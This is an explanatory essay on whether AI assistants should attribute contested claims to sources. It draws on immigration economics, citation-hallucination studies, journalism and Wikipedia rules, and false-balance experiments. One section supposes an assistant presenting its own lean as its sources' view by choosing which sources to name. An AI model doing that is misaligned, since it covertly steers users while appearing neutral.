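# Should AI assistants attribute contested claims to sources?

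## What it means to attribute a claim rather than assert it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People sometimes ask it questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether more immigration takes jobs from US citizens or creates jobs for them. The assistant can assert an answer as fact, or it can attribute each answer to those who hold it. Developers can train either behaviour, and they have to decide whether an assistant should routinely attribute disputed claims.

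In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used the immigration question and four other policy questions in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. All five were on topics that had polarized both Democrats and Republicans in pretests.

Economists have studied immigration's effect on employment for decades, with mixed results. *Immigration and the Economic Status of African-American Men* (Borjas, Grogger and Hanson, 2010) used US censuses from 1960 to 2000 to estimate that when immigration raised the supply of workers in a skill group by 10%, the employment rate of Black men in that group fell by 5.9 percentage points. *Immigration and Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined the firms immigrants start and concluded that immigrants act more as "job creators" than "job takers". *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux* (Caiumi and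 Peri, 2025) estimated that immigration raises the employment of US natives.

A much broader review is *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The panel behind it, which included Borjas, reported that most studies find little effect on the employment of natives. The announcement, *New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016), also mentions narrower losses: recent immigrants seem to lower the employment rate of earlier immigrants, and native teenagers work fewer hours. Economists disagree partly because the effect is hard to measure. Nobody can observe what employment would have been without immigrants, and they tend to settle where jobs are already growing, so every estimate rests on assumptions that another economist can dispute.

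### Five answers to the same question

An assistant could turn this literature into any of the following.

- A bare assertion: "Immigration creates more jobs for US citizens than it takes."
- An assertion with a link: the same sentence, followed by a link to the paper by Azoulay and colleagues.
- A claim attributed to a named study: "In a 2022 study of US administrative data, Azoulay and colleagues found that immigrants act more as job creators than as job takers."
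- A vague attribution: "Experts say that immigration creates more jobs for US citizens than it takes."
- An attributed dispute with a judgement: "Economists disagree. Borjas and colleagues found in 2010 that immigration lowered the employment of Black men in the skill groups it enlarged. Caiumi and Peri found in 2025 that it raises natives' employment. A National Academies panel reviewed the research in 2017 and reported that most studies find little effect. On balance the evidence favours a small effect overall, with losses likelier for some groups than for others."

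To assert a claim is to state it as true in one's own voice. A bare assertion gives a reader who doubts it no source to check.

Citing a source means attaching a link or reference to a sentence. The linked answer lets the reader check the source, but it is still an assertion, because the assistant still presents the sentence as true. The linked paper also supports less than the sentence claims. Azoulay and colleagues studied firms founded by immigrants, and a job at such a firm may go to a citizen or to another immigrant. A reader would have to open the paper to notice the difference.

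Attributing a claim means saying in the sentence itself who holds or reported it. "Immigration creates more jobs than it takes" is true only if immigration does that. "These economists found that immigrants act more as job creators" is true as long as the economists reported that finding, even if they made a mistake. By attributing the claim, the assistant commits itself to less and tells the reader whose finding it is.

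"Experts say" is phrased as an attribution, but readers can't use it to look up the source or find out how many experts disagree. The Online News Association's *Sources*, an ethics guide for journalists, calls for at least a source's name, affiliation and any title, plus details that may signal bias, such as a drug maker's funding of research on its own drug. By that standard, attributing a claim to unnamed experts is close to asserting it, except that it lends the claim some authority.

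To adjudicate is to tell the reader which side of a factual dispute the evidence favours. In the last sentence of the longest answer, the assistant adjudicates by asserting a judgement in its own voice. An assistant could try to avoid this by stopping at the panel's conclusion, but it would then be choosing the panel to settle the dispute, and the panel finished its work eight years before Caiumi and Peri published theirs. An answer can therefore both attribute and assert, and a rule that assistants should attribute contested claims doesn't settle whether they should also adjudicate.

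The rule applies only to contested claims, those on which informed, credible sources disagree. A claim is not contested merely because it is unpopular or because a few people deny it. The rule is awkward to apply to the immigration question, which combines several claims. Most studies find that immigration has a small effect on natives' employment overall, but its effect on particular groups is much less settled.

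Politics also makes it harder to decide which claims are contested. A White House news release in 2026 declared that "Mass deportations = more jobs". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that economists have repeatedly disputed this. Cox and East (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, compared areas where Immigration and Customs Enforcement arrests jumped with areas where they rose less, and found that fewer US-born men were working where arrests had jumped. Employment fell by 1.3% among US-born men with no more than a high-school education, according to CU Boulder's *Heightened ICE enforcement harms US-born workers, shrinks workforce* (2026). Before an assistant can treat the effect of deportations on jobs as contested, its training or instructions have to determine whether a White House release counts as an informed source on labour economics.

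Researchers who build these systems use the word "attribution" more loosely. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found the word used for almost any link between generated text and a source. Their term "narrative citation", for a reference that forms part of the running prose, comes closest to attribution in the narrow sense. But 62% of the studies used in-line citations, which come directly after a claim. Much of the research on attribution has therefore measured citation, and results about links may not apply to sentences that name a source.

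### Training and retrieval

The claims in an assistant's answer come from what the model learned in training and from documents the system fetches when the user asks.

In the main phase of training, the model predicts the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words more likely. Facts that recur in the text leave a trace in those numbers, but the model does not keep the documents, apart from passages it happens to have memorized. A card headed "ChatGPT is not a database" in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching AI literacy, makes the point that a finished model cannot go back and find where an answer came from.

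A model may have encountered the claim that most studies find little effect of immigration on natives' employment in the National Academies report, news stories about the report, lecture notes and arguments on internet forums. All of these would have pushed the model's parameters in the same direction, and nothing in training tied the claim to any one of them. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) points out that standard training doesn't account for a later need to cite sources. Without a record of sources, answers from training are hard to fact-check, a weakness that *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) also describes.

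A model will still produce a source if the user asks for one. It generates authors and titles like any other text, so the reference may look plausible but not exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references from memory and searched for each one in three databases. He could not confirm 11.4% of the references from the best model and 56.8% of those from the worst. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a wider range across 13 models, from 14% to 95%.

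Models are least accurate at recalling who wrote obscure papers. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. For each paper, they pooled the true and generated names and counted the share that the model had invented or missed. That share was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. When they gave the models a choice of answers instead, the results suggested that the models often had the information in some form but failed to recall it.

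These limits are not fixed. The models tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026, and some kinds of source are easier to cite than others. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the best models almost never cited a nonexistent section of a statute from memory. Statutes are probably easier to cite than most sources because they have standard names and numbered sections. Even when a cited section exists, it may not support the assistant's claim.

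Developers can also change the training itself. Models can answer correctly and still invent the citation. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by adding each document's title to its text during further training, then adding synthetic questions and answers that went from title to fact and from fact to title. On two small models, the synthetic material raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone. That is a large gain, but still well short of a model that can name the origin of anything it has learned. An ordinary assistant that always named a source would have to name many from memory, which is least reliable for the specialized studies that contested questions tend to depend on.

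Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked, typically through a web search. The system usually gives the model the fetched text along with the question, so the assistant can draw on that text and copy the document's title and address into its answer. This helps only if the model searches. In *NitiBench+*, the leading commercial models cited almost no nonexistent sections when they had a search tool, while the models that kept inventing sections rarely or never used the tool.

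Even when a system retrieves documents, a source can support an answer without having helped produce it. Some of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed write the answer first and look for a matching source afterwards. A model given a document can also still answer from its training. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked four fairly small models for the capital of France after showing them a one-sentence document. The models answered "Paris" both when the sentence gave Paris as the capital and when it was about snow melting on the hills.

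### How a model acquires a habit

A model trained only to predict text will attribute claims about as often as the text it imitates. To change that, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many questions.

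If the graders regularly score the answer naming Azoulay and colleagues above the bare assertion, the model will learn to name studies more often, even though no one wrote a rule requiring it. This will happen whether or not the graders checked the studies, because the training algorithm receives only the scores.

### Two hypotheses about the habit

Attribution may help users judge what to believe. Someone who reads that Borjas and colleagues found job losses can look up the paper and learn that the figure concerns Black men in the last four decades of the twentieth century. They can also check what else these economists have published and who disagrees with them. If the answer names economists on both sides, the user learns that the claim is disputed, which a bare assertion would not show. The Online News Association similarly advises journalists to attribute information clearly enough for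 readers to assess its reliability for themselves.

The opposing hypothesis is that attribution lets a model present its own lean as the view of its sources, by choosing which sources to name. An assistant could answer the immigration question by citing only the study by Borjas and colleagues, or only the one by Azoulay and colleagues. Either answer would be accurate, but the two would leave users with opposite impressions. With a bare assertion, the reader can at least see that the assistant has taken a side.

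Apart from the problem of selection, an assistant can misread a source. For instance, it might cite Cox and East as evidence that new arrivals create jobs, but they studied the effects of the government arresting and removing immigrants, and arrivals need not have the opposite effect. An assistant can also make a claim from its training and add a source afterward. And attribution can make a settled matter look open. "According to climate scientists, burning fossil fuels warms the planet" is true, but the opening words can make readers wonder who disagrees.

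The two hypotheses can both be right, for different users or claims, but they predict different effects on trust. Calibration is how closely users' trust in answers matches how often the answers are right. Discrimination is users' ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. A user who feels 70% sure of every answer from an assistant that is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If attribution helps people judge claims, it should improve discrimination, with trust falling when the named source is weak or does not support the claim. If attribution mostly makes claims seem more credible than they are, trust should rise whenever a source is named, and users' opinions should drift towards whichever side the model names.

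## When news agencies and Wikipedia attribute a claim, and what readers learn from it

News agencies and Wikipedia worked out rules for attribution long before AI assistants existed. A news agency supplies stories that newspapers, broadcasters and websites republish. The Associated Press (2024), in its *Statement of News Values and Principles*, estimates that more than half the world's population sees its material on any given day. An agency's customers have different politics, so it has to write sentences they can all publish. Wikipedia has a similar problem, because volunteers who disagree have to settle on a single article about immigration or abortion.

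### When to attribute

The Associated Press requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. For example, a reporter can state the result of a Senate vote they watched, but if a senator tells them how a closed meeting went, they have to name the senator.

Reuters tells reporters in its *Handbook of Journalism* (2008) to give a source for every statement except established facts; information clearly in the public domain, such as court documents; and events at which a Reuters journalist was present. Contentious events may need a source even when a Reuters journalist was there. A reporter can describe a state funeral without giving a source, but if police beat a student at the funeral, the story should name the Reuters photographer who saw it.

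Not every newsroom attributes this much. Poynter (2003), a US journalism institute, described the range of opinion in *Attribution and Sourcing*. The strictest journalists would attribute everything except established knowledge and what the reporter saw. More relaxed ones object that too much attribution clutters a report, and that reporters should verify claims rather than just attribute them to sources.

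Wikipedia's editors may not add their own observations or research to an article, so whether a claim counts as contested depends on whether reliable published sources disagree. Under the site's neutrality policy, editors must not state seriously contested assertions as facts. If reliable sources conflict, editors have to attribute each claim to whoever holds it. They also must not state uncontested facts as opinions. An article should have "the sky is blue", not that a named author believes it is. A footnote is still welcome, but the wording must not make the fact look disputed.

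Editors can also replace a judgement with the facts behind it instead of attributing it. An article can only report who holds the opinion that "John Doe is the best baseball player", but it can assert that Doe had the highest batting average in the major leagues from 2003 to 2006, because even people who prefer another player will accept that. An assistant could often do the same with a contested claim by stating the parts that nobody disputes and attributing only the rest.

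An AI assistant does not witness events, and almost everything it can tell a user about the world comes from material that other people produced, so a literal reading of the AP's rule would require it to attribute every disputable fact. "Disputable" covers far more than "contested", since somebody can dispute almost anything. An answer about the causes of the First World War would name a historian in nearly every sentence, and the reader could not tell from the wording which claims historians argue about. Wikipedia's rule against stating facts as opinions is meant to prevent this.

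The AP's rule leaves room for facts the writer has confirmed, and an assistant can confirm some facts by running a calculation or reading the ruling in a court filing. But the AP would not accept such a check in its own stories. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), the agency holds that AI cannot replace source verification or fact-checking, and that a journalist must review everything an AI system produces.

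Wikipedia is therefore the closer model for an assistant, since its editors also depend on what other people have published. But its two rules only work if editors can agree on which sources are reliable and whether those sources disagree. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argues that editors get this wrong by ignoring scholars they don't respect. One of his examples is the article on Yahweh, which treats it as agreed that Israelite religion was originally polytheistic. Sanger considers this only the view of secular professors, and says that many serious religious scholars of the Bible reject it. He is objecting to how editors decide which scholars are reliable, since the rules would require attribution if these scholars counted as reliable sources on the point. The developers of an assistant would face the same complaint whichever way they decided.

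### Whom to name, and in what words

Reuters ranks a Reuters journalist or camera at the scene as the best source, followed by a source it can name, and then an anonymous source. Among anonymous sources, the strongest are people with real authority over the matter, such as a foreign minister on foreign policy. Next come official sources, such as a company's spokesperson, and then looser groups such as "diplomatic sources". Reuters' more recent *Standards & Values* is a little less absolute. It describes the agency's own witness as "generally" the best source and a named source as preferable "in most circumstances".

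This ranking mostly reflects how close a source is to an event. That is sensible for a plane crash or a merger, but less useful for the questions on which an assistant most needs guidance, such as how immigration affects employment, which no one witnesses the way a pilot witnesses a crash. The ranking also treats a source as an authority only within its field, and that still applies to these questions. Reuters notes that the foreign minister may not be an authority on finance.

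On general questions, Wikipedia treats a view according to how widely reliable sources share it. Editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent people who hold it. A view that only a tiny minority holds generally doesn't belong in any article except one about that view. The policy's example of misleading attribution is a sentence saying that Simon Wiesenthal affirms that the Holocaust was a program of extermination and David Irving disputes it. The sentence reports both men's views correctly, but naming one person for each side makes the conclusion of nearly every historian look like one man's opinion and a Holocaust denier look like his equal.

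Both agencies and Wikipedia reject vague attribution. Reuters forbids its reporters to quote "sources" or "observers" without further description. It also bans "informed sources" and "reliable sources", since it wouldn't quote uninformed or unreliable ones, and reporters must not write "sources" when they have only one. The AP doesn't let reporters attribute views to unnamed "diplomats" or "analysts" when they could easily get those views on the record. Wikipedia's editors call phrases such as "many people think" weasel words, and the policy allows "most people think" only if a published survey supports it. By that standard an assistant could write "most economists think" if it could cite a survey of economists, but the "experts say" answer to the immigration question would fail all three sets of rules.

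A name alone may not be enough for the reader to judge a source. In an invented example in the Reuters handbook, an analyst predicts that a company's shares will rise by 20%. The story should give his name and employer and add that his firm owns 7.3% of the company. The AP likewise wants reporters to describe an anonymous source's motive for talking when relevant. An assistant that named an economist but left out a relevant interest would technically follow these rules but miss much of their purpose.

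The AP tells reporters to put the attribution in the same sentence as the information, just before or just after it, and to repeat it later if there is any doubt about whose claim it is. Reuters normally prefers to open a story with the news and then give the source, but it puts the source first for allegations, weak sources and major figures. In its model sentence, "Gallic leader Vercingetorix accused Emperor Julius Caesar of genocide", readers learn who is making the accusation before they learn what it is. The order matters for an AI assistant too, because users skim.

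The choice of verb can also suggest an opinion. In 2008 Reuters warned that "claimed" and even "according to" can suggest that the reporter doubts the source. The later text no longer mentions those words, but it adds "insists" to a list of words that may suggest the reporter is taking sides. Wikipedia's policy includes a similar warning about "claim" and recommends "said". If an assistant wrote that one economist "found" a result and another "claimed" the opposite, it would be telling the user whom to believe without giving a reason.

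### Wikipedia's public list of source ratings

Wikipedia's editors have argued about some sources so often that in 2018 they began to keep a list of the outcomes, the perennial sources list, which has five categories. Generally reliable sources, such as The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera, have a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking. Sources are marginally reliable if editors have no consensus on them or if special conditions apply. Editors should normally avoid generally unreliable sources and almost never use deprecated ones, with exceptions such as citing a publication's description of itself. The last category is for websites on the spam blacklist, usually because people kept adding links to them. Editors still have to consider whether a source suits the particular claim, so the list does not approve or ban any source outright.

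Many of Wikipedia's source ratings depend on the topic or the date. In 2010 editors decided that Fox News was biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they became more cautious about its coverage of science and politics, and by June 2024 they rated that coverage generally unreliable, while its local affiliates kept their earlier rating. CNET, a technology site, has separate ratings for the years before it changed owners in 2020, the two years after that, and the period after it began publishing AI-generated articles. A developer who gave each outlet a single score would lose these distinctions.

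Wikipedia's editors set the ratings in public discussions, which are archived for anyone to read, but the ratings are still controversial. When editors restricted the use of the Daily Mail in 2017, they cited its poor fact-checking and fabrication, while an editorial in The Times suggested that they mainly disliked the paper's opinions. In 2024, after two months of discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The ratings also vary by language. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, whereas the English one has deprecated several Iranian state outlets.

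Choosing sources is still political when the list is public, but critics can find the decision they object to and the editors' reasons for it. If a preference for certain sources exists only in a model's parameters, critics would have to infer it from many answers.

### What attribution does for the writer

These rules appear to serve readers. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued that they also protect reporters. Tuchman, who had observed journalists at a daily newspaper, noted that they write under deadlines and fear libel suits and reprimands from their editors. They cope by following procedures they can point to if someone accuses them of bias.

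In one of Tuchman's examples, a senator says the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a type of missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, and perhaps not at all. But it is a fact that the senator said it, even if the claim is false. The reporter can print the statement, add a denial from the other side, and call the story objective. Readers learn who made each claim, but not whether the United States has fallen behind.

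Reporters can also use quotation to bring in their own views. A reporter who can't write that a policy has failed can telephone people until one of them says it, and then quote that person. Tuchman observed that by adding names and quotations, reporters can remove their own opinions from a story while getting others to express them. Half a century later, people have the same worry about AI assistants laundering opinions.

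The Reuters handbook supports Tuchman surprisingly well. It concedes that a named source may be no more reliable than an anonymous one, and recommends named sources partly because they give more protection if someone challenges the story. Reuters also forbids reporters to give their own view of an investment and requires them to take any such judgement from a named third party. A reporter who thinks a share is overpriced can therefore include that opinion only by finding an analyst who agrees. The handbook also warns that selective quotation can be unbalanced, and that reporters remain responsible, including legally, for what their named sources say.

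A report full of verifiable facts from named and authoritative sources can still be disputed, although the AP says it can't. The sources may be wrong, and the reporter may have picked them because they were convenient.

A good reply to Tuchman is that readers can check a named source. The name protects the reporter, but it also lets a reader find out whether the senator made the statement, what the senator knows about missiles, and who pays for the senator's campaigns. Such checks are better at exposing misquotation and bad sources than a slanted choice of sources. A reader who looks up the senator won't learn about the five other senators the reporter called first. Readers would have to know the subject already or research it independently to discover them, and those prepared to do that have less need of the story.

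### Stories that leave a factual dispute open

When a journalist quotes two conflicting claims without saying which is right, press critics call it "he said, she said" reporting. A few experiments have compared such stories with ones in which the journalist does say which is right.

*Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (Ohio State University, 2011) describes one of the earliest experiments on how reporting disputed claims affects readers. Raymond Pingree gave 538 college students one of four versions of an invented news story about a fictional health care bill. In every version, opponents said the bill would cost far more than its estimated $200 million and would duplicate Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Two versions left these disputes open, while the other two added facts that showed which side was right. Afterwards the students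 rated how far they agreed with three statements about finding the truth in politics, such as "If I wanted to, I could figure out the facts behind most political disputes." Pingree calls this kind of confidence epistemic political efficacy.

Among students interested in health care, those who had read an unresolved story felt less able to find the truth than those who had read a resolved one. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the difference. It presents the result as harm done by passive reporting, while a passage from Pingree's article, reproduced in the blog post *Political Efficacy and Journalism* (2011), presents it as a gain from adjudication. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because every student read some version of the story and there is no baseline for how confident they would have been without it.

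Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014) tested a wider set of outcomes in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*. Their 436 undergraduates read a story about a protest over labour and environmental issues, in which the protesters and a corporation disputed the facts. Half the students also read three additional paragraphs in which the journalist assessed the claims and found that each side was partly right and partly wrong.

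The students who read the additional paragraphs had more accurate beliefs afterward, whatever their politics. They also liked the article better, according to the American Press Institute's summary of the study. On scales from 0 to 10, they gave it an average of 5.64 for being unbiased and credible, compared with 5.23 for the version without adjudication. The averages were 4.45 and 3.80 for satisfying a need for information, and 5.97 and 5.56 for willingness to read another story on related issues. These differences are small, and some of the gain in satisfaction may be because the longer article contained more information.

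Among students who weren't much interested in the issues, however, adjudication lowered confidence in their ability to find the truth in politics, even though they had learned more accurate facts. Perhaps a mixed verdict on several claims is hard work for someone who doesn't care about the dispute, though the experiment did not test that explanation. If it is right, this may be less of a problem for assistants than for newspapers. People come across news stories while looking for something else, but someone who asks an assistant about a dispute usually has at least some interest in the answer.

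The verdict in the 2014 story was also unusually easy to accept because it gave something to each side, so readers had little reason to feel that the journalist had turned against them. The American Press Institute points out that facts often favour one side, and that many disputes are more partisan than this one. The stories in Pingree's earlier experiment did favour one side, but they were about an imaginary bill that nobody had any prior loyalty to. The favourable ratings therefore may not apply to an assistant that tells a committed partisan that the other party is right.

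### Quoting one expert on each side

Those experiments concerned disputes that a journalist could resolve by looking up the facts. Often readers have to rely on expert opinion instead, so it matters how many experts hold each view. Journalists call it false balance when a story treats two sides equally although nearly all of the evidence or expert opinion supports one of them.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether journalists who quote both sides can avoid misleading readers by also reporting how many experts are on each side. He began with films because the website Metacritic publishes professional critics' scores for them. He chose five films that nearly all critics had praised and five that had divided them, and removed the titles and the actors' names. For every film, participants saw a table showing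 how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, and estimated the site's overall score out of 100. Some participants also saw one excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and were told that the excerpts had been chosen this way.

The excerpts added very little information to the table, yet participants who read them distinguished less clearly between the praised films and the divisive ones. Koehler repeated the experiment twice with the same result, with about 740 participants in all. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, where researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. Even then, the shift in points was modest. The excerpts lowered the average estimate for the praised films from 88.9 to 84.0 and left the estimate for the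 divisive films almost unchanged.

The excerpts had a much bigger effect on the participants' general impression of the critics. In the last experiment, participants rated how much the critics had agreed across all ten films. The average rating was 3.63 among those who had seen only the tables, 2.53 among those who had also read the two extreme excerpts, and 4.48 among those who had read two typical excerpts for each film. So quotations can also make experts seem more united than they seem from the numbers alone. An assistant that quoted two mainstream economists could create that impression without misreporting either of them.

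Koehler then turned to economics in a study with 393 participants, using real answers from a University of Chicago panel of prominent economists. The panel had largely agreed on two of the statements he chose and was split on the other two. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 2% disagreed. But only 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Each participant saw one statement with the percentages. Some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The comment in favor of the carbon tax statement was "This is as clear as economics gets", with a brief explanation.

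The pair of comments made participants see less agreement among the economists on the statements where the economists did agree, but made little difference on the split statements. The effect was small, at about 3% of the variation in the answers that other factors had not explained, though it appeared even with the exact percentages on the same screen. Participants who had read the comments were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy.

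Showing the percentages before the comments rather than after them didn't help. The order of the two comments had no effect on how much agreement participants saw, but it did affect their support for using the panel's opinion to guide policy. On a five-point scale, that support averaged 3.25 when the economist who agreed came first and 2.87 when the dissenter came first.

Koehler suggests several possible causes. Readers may not discount the dissenter enough, even when they know that someone sought out a dissenter. Seeing two positions may lead them to think of opinion as split into two camps, which pulls their estimates towards the middle. Or the conflict itself may leave them feeling generally uncertain. If the cause is that readers imagine two camps, an assistant might do better to quote experts in proportion to how many hold each view. Koehler proposed an experiment on proportional quoting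 but did not run it.

Koehler measured what people thought about experts, not what they came to believe about carbon taxes or films, and he avoided topics on which people already hold strong opinions. A later study tested climate change, a more heated topic. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that presenting both sides can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus. According to a second account from the university, this happened regardless of who the contrarian was, but readers gave the contrarians less weight if they also read a statement emphasizing that experts broadly agree. Koehler cites earlier work, on vaccines and other topics, in which information about the balance of expert opinion also weakened the effect of false balance. Such information seems to help, but in Koehler's experiments even exact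 percentages did not remove the problem.

### Attributing a dispute without settling it

These experiments suggest that attributing both sides and then stopping serves the user in some kinds of dispute but not in others. Stopping there can seem modest because the assistant has not imposed an opinion.

If the evidence resolves a factual question, reporting only the competing claims can leave readers with less accurate beliefs than also giving an assessment, as it did for the students who read about the protest. Such a claim may not count as contested under the definition used here. For example, two politicians can contradict each other about what a bill contains even though every informed source that has read it agrees. Under Wikipedia's two rules, an assistant would state what the bill contains and attribute only the politicians' descriptions of it.

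When most experts agree and a few dissent, naming one person on each side is the worst available format. Adding how many experts hold each view is better, though the pairing still influenced Koehler's participants. An assistant could instead state the consensus and leave out the dissenter, as Wikipedia does with views held by tiny minorities. Sanger's objection would then apply, and a user who had already heard the dissenting view would get no help with it.

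In Koehler's experiment, attribution without a verdict did little harm when experts really were divided. Participants who read one economist supporting the minimum-wage claim and one opposing it understood that the panel was split about as well as the other participants did. Of the findings in these studies, this one most strongly supports attributing contested claims, but it applies only if the assistant has correctly judged that the claim is contested.

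The immigration question falls between these cases. An answer that only contrasted Borjas and colleagues with Caiumi and Peri would be like Koehler's pair of comments without the table. A user might reasonably conclude that economists are evenly divided between large losses and gains, which is not what the National Academies panel reported. The longest of the five sample answers includes the panel's finding and its own judgement, and on this evidence it should leave a more accurate impression. Users may still think the field is more divided than it is, because the two opposing studies are more vivid than the panel's summary of the research.

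The experiments are less informative about how often an assistant should say which side is right. Pingree and his colleagues wrote both the disputes and the facts that resolved them, so their journalist was always right. Readers would probably accept a wrong verdict too if it came with the same confident paragraphs of evidence. The benefit of an assistant's verdicts therefore depends on how often they are right, and the assistant is likely to make most of its mistakes on the hard questions where users most want a verdict.

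## How an assistant decides that a claim is contested

In Koehler's experiments, a pair of opposing comments did little harm when the economists really were split. An assistant can rely on that result only if it can tell a dispute like the one over the minimum wage from a near-consensus like the one on the carbon tax. It makes this judgment in seconds, usually without telling the user, while Wikipedia's editors sometimes argue for months about whether a claim is contested.

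In an ordinary assistant, the model decides whether a claim is contested while writing the answer, without a separate component that labels claims. If the answer opens with "Economists disagree", the rest will describe a disagreement. That opening depends on the text the model learned from and any documents it has just retrieved, and neither reliably shows what experts think. People write a lot about some settled questions, and a real dispute among specialists may fill only a few journal articles.

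### Disagreement about facts, forecasts and values

A user who asks whether their state should abolish the death penalty raises at least three questions. One is the factual question of whether executions have deterred murder. Another is a forecast of whether murders would rise in that state after abolition. The third is the value question of whether a state may kill a prisoner at all, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on every fact.

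People disagree about whether capital punishment lowers homicide rates, raises them or has no effect. The US National Research Council (2012) reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* and concluded that they were not informative on this question. An assistant that quoted one study on each side would suggest that both sides have good evidence, when the council found that neither does. It would do better to say that nobody knows and cite the council for that judgement.

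An assistant can't yet report the outcome of a forecast, but it can report how likely informed people think each outcome is, and later events will show who was right. Criminologists know more than other people about murder rates, but this gives them no special authority on whether execution is moral, which is a question of value. An assistant that labels the whole topic of the death penalty "controversial" may therefore hedge on facts it could have stated, or rule on a moral question because it has good data on a factual one.

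The assistant also has to judge how evenly opinion divides, and counting sources is a poor way to do it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. In an extreme case, a search engine returns ten web pages that repeat one press release. An assistant that treats them as ten independent opinions will overestimate support for the claim.

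### Attributing settled facts and asserting disputed ones

Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones. Other large studies have had the same result. If an assistant writes that "some researchers say the MMR vaccine does not cause autism", the sentence is true, but a parent could reasonably conclude that other researchers have found that it does.

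An assistant could make this mistake by trusting an official source. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although the evidence had not changed. A model that counted any national health agency as an informed source would then have had to treat the question as contested.

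The opposite mistake is to assert as fact a claim that informed people dispute. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called the coronavirus man-made, and in May it stopped, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. US intelligence agencies have since reached different conclusions. Several leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, while in January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely. Most of these judgements came with low confidence. An assistant that learned mainly from the news coverage of 2020 might have told users as fact that the virus had a natural origin.

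Developers can trade one error for the other. If they train a model to treat a claim as contested at the first sign of dissent, it will rarely assert a disputed claim, but it will also hedge on settled claims, such as the safety of vaccines. If they train it to do so only when dissent is strong, it will hedge less but sometimes be confidently wrong. Changing this threshold doesn't make the model better at telling contested claims from settled ones.

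### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included a section on not trying to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user believes that the Earth is flat. The recommended reply presented the round Earth as the consensus among scientists, so OpenAI was recommending attribution even for a fact this well settled. When the user insisted, the assistant was to say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

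Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this approach seemed to let popular opinion decide what counted as true. Mowshowitz proposed that OpenAI separate facts from values.

OpenAI had rewritten the section by February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a group of principles called "Seek the truth together", under which the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda. One principle was "Assume an objective point of view", and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The principle also separated several kinds of question, much as Mowshowitz had wanted. The assistant was to directly answer plain factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and moral questions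 on which cultures and legal systems broadly agree, such as whether slavery is wrong. On questions where reasonable people disagree, such as whether the death penalty is justified or whether there is a God, it was to describe the main views without advocating one.

This rule was mainly about balance. It nearly required attribution, since an assistant can hardly represent a viewpoint without indicating that somebody holds it, but the assistant could have complied by writing only "supporters argue" and "critics say". The assistant also had to work out which sources were reliable and which viewpoints were significant.

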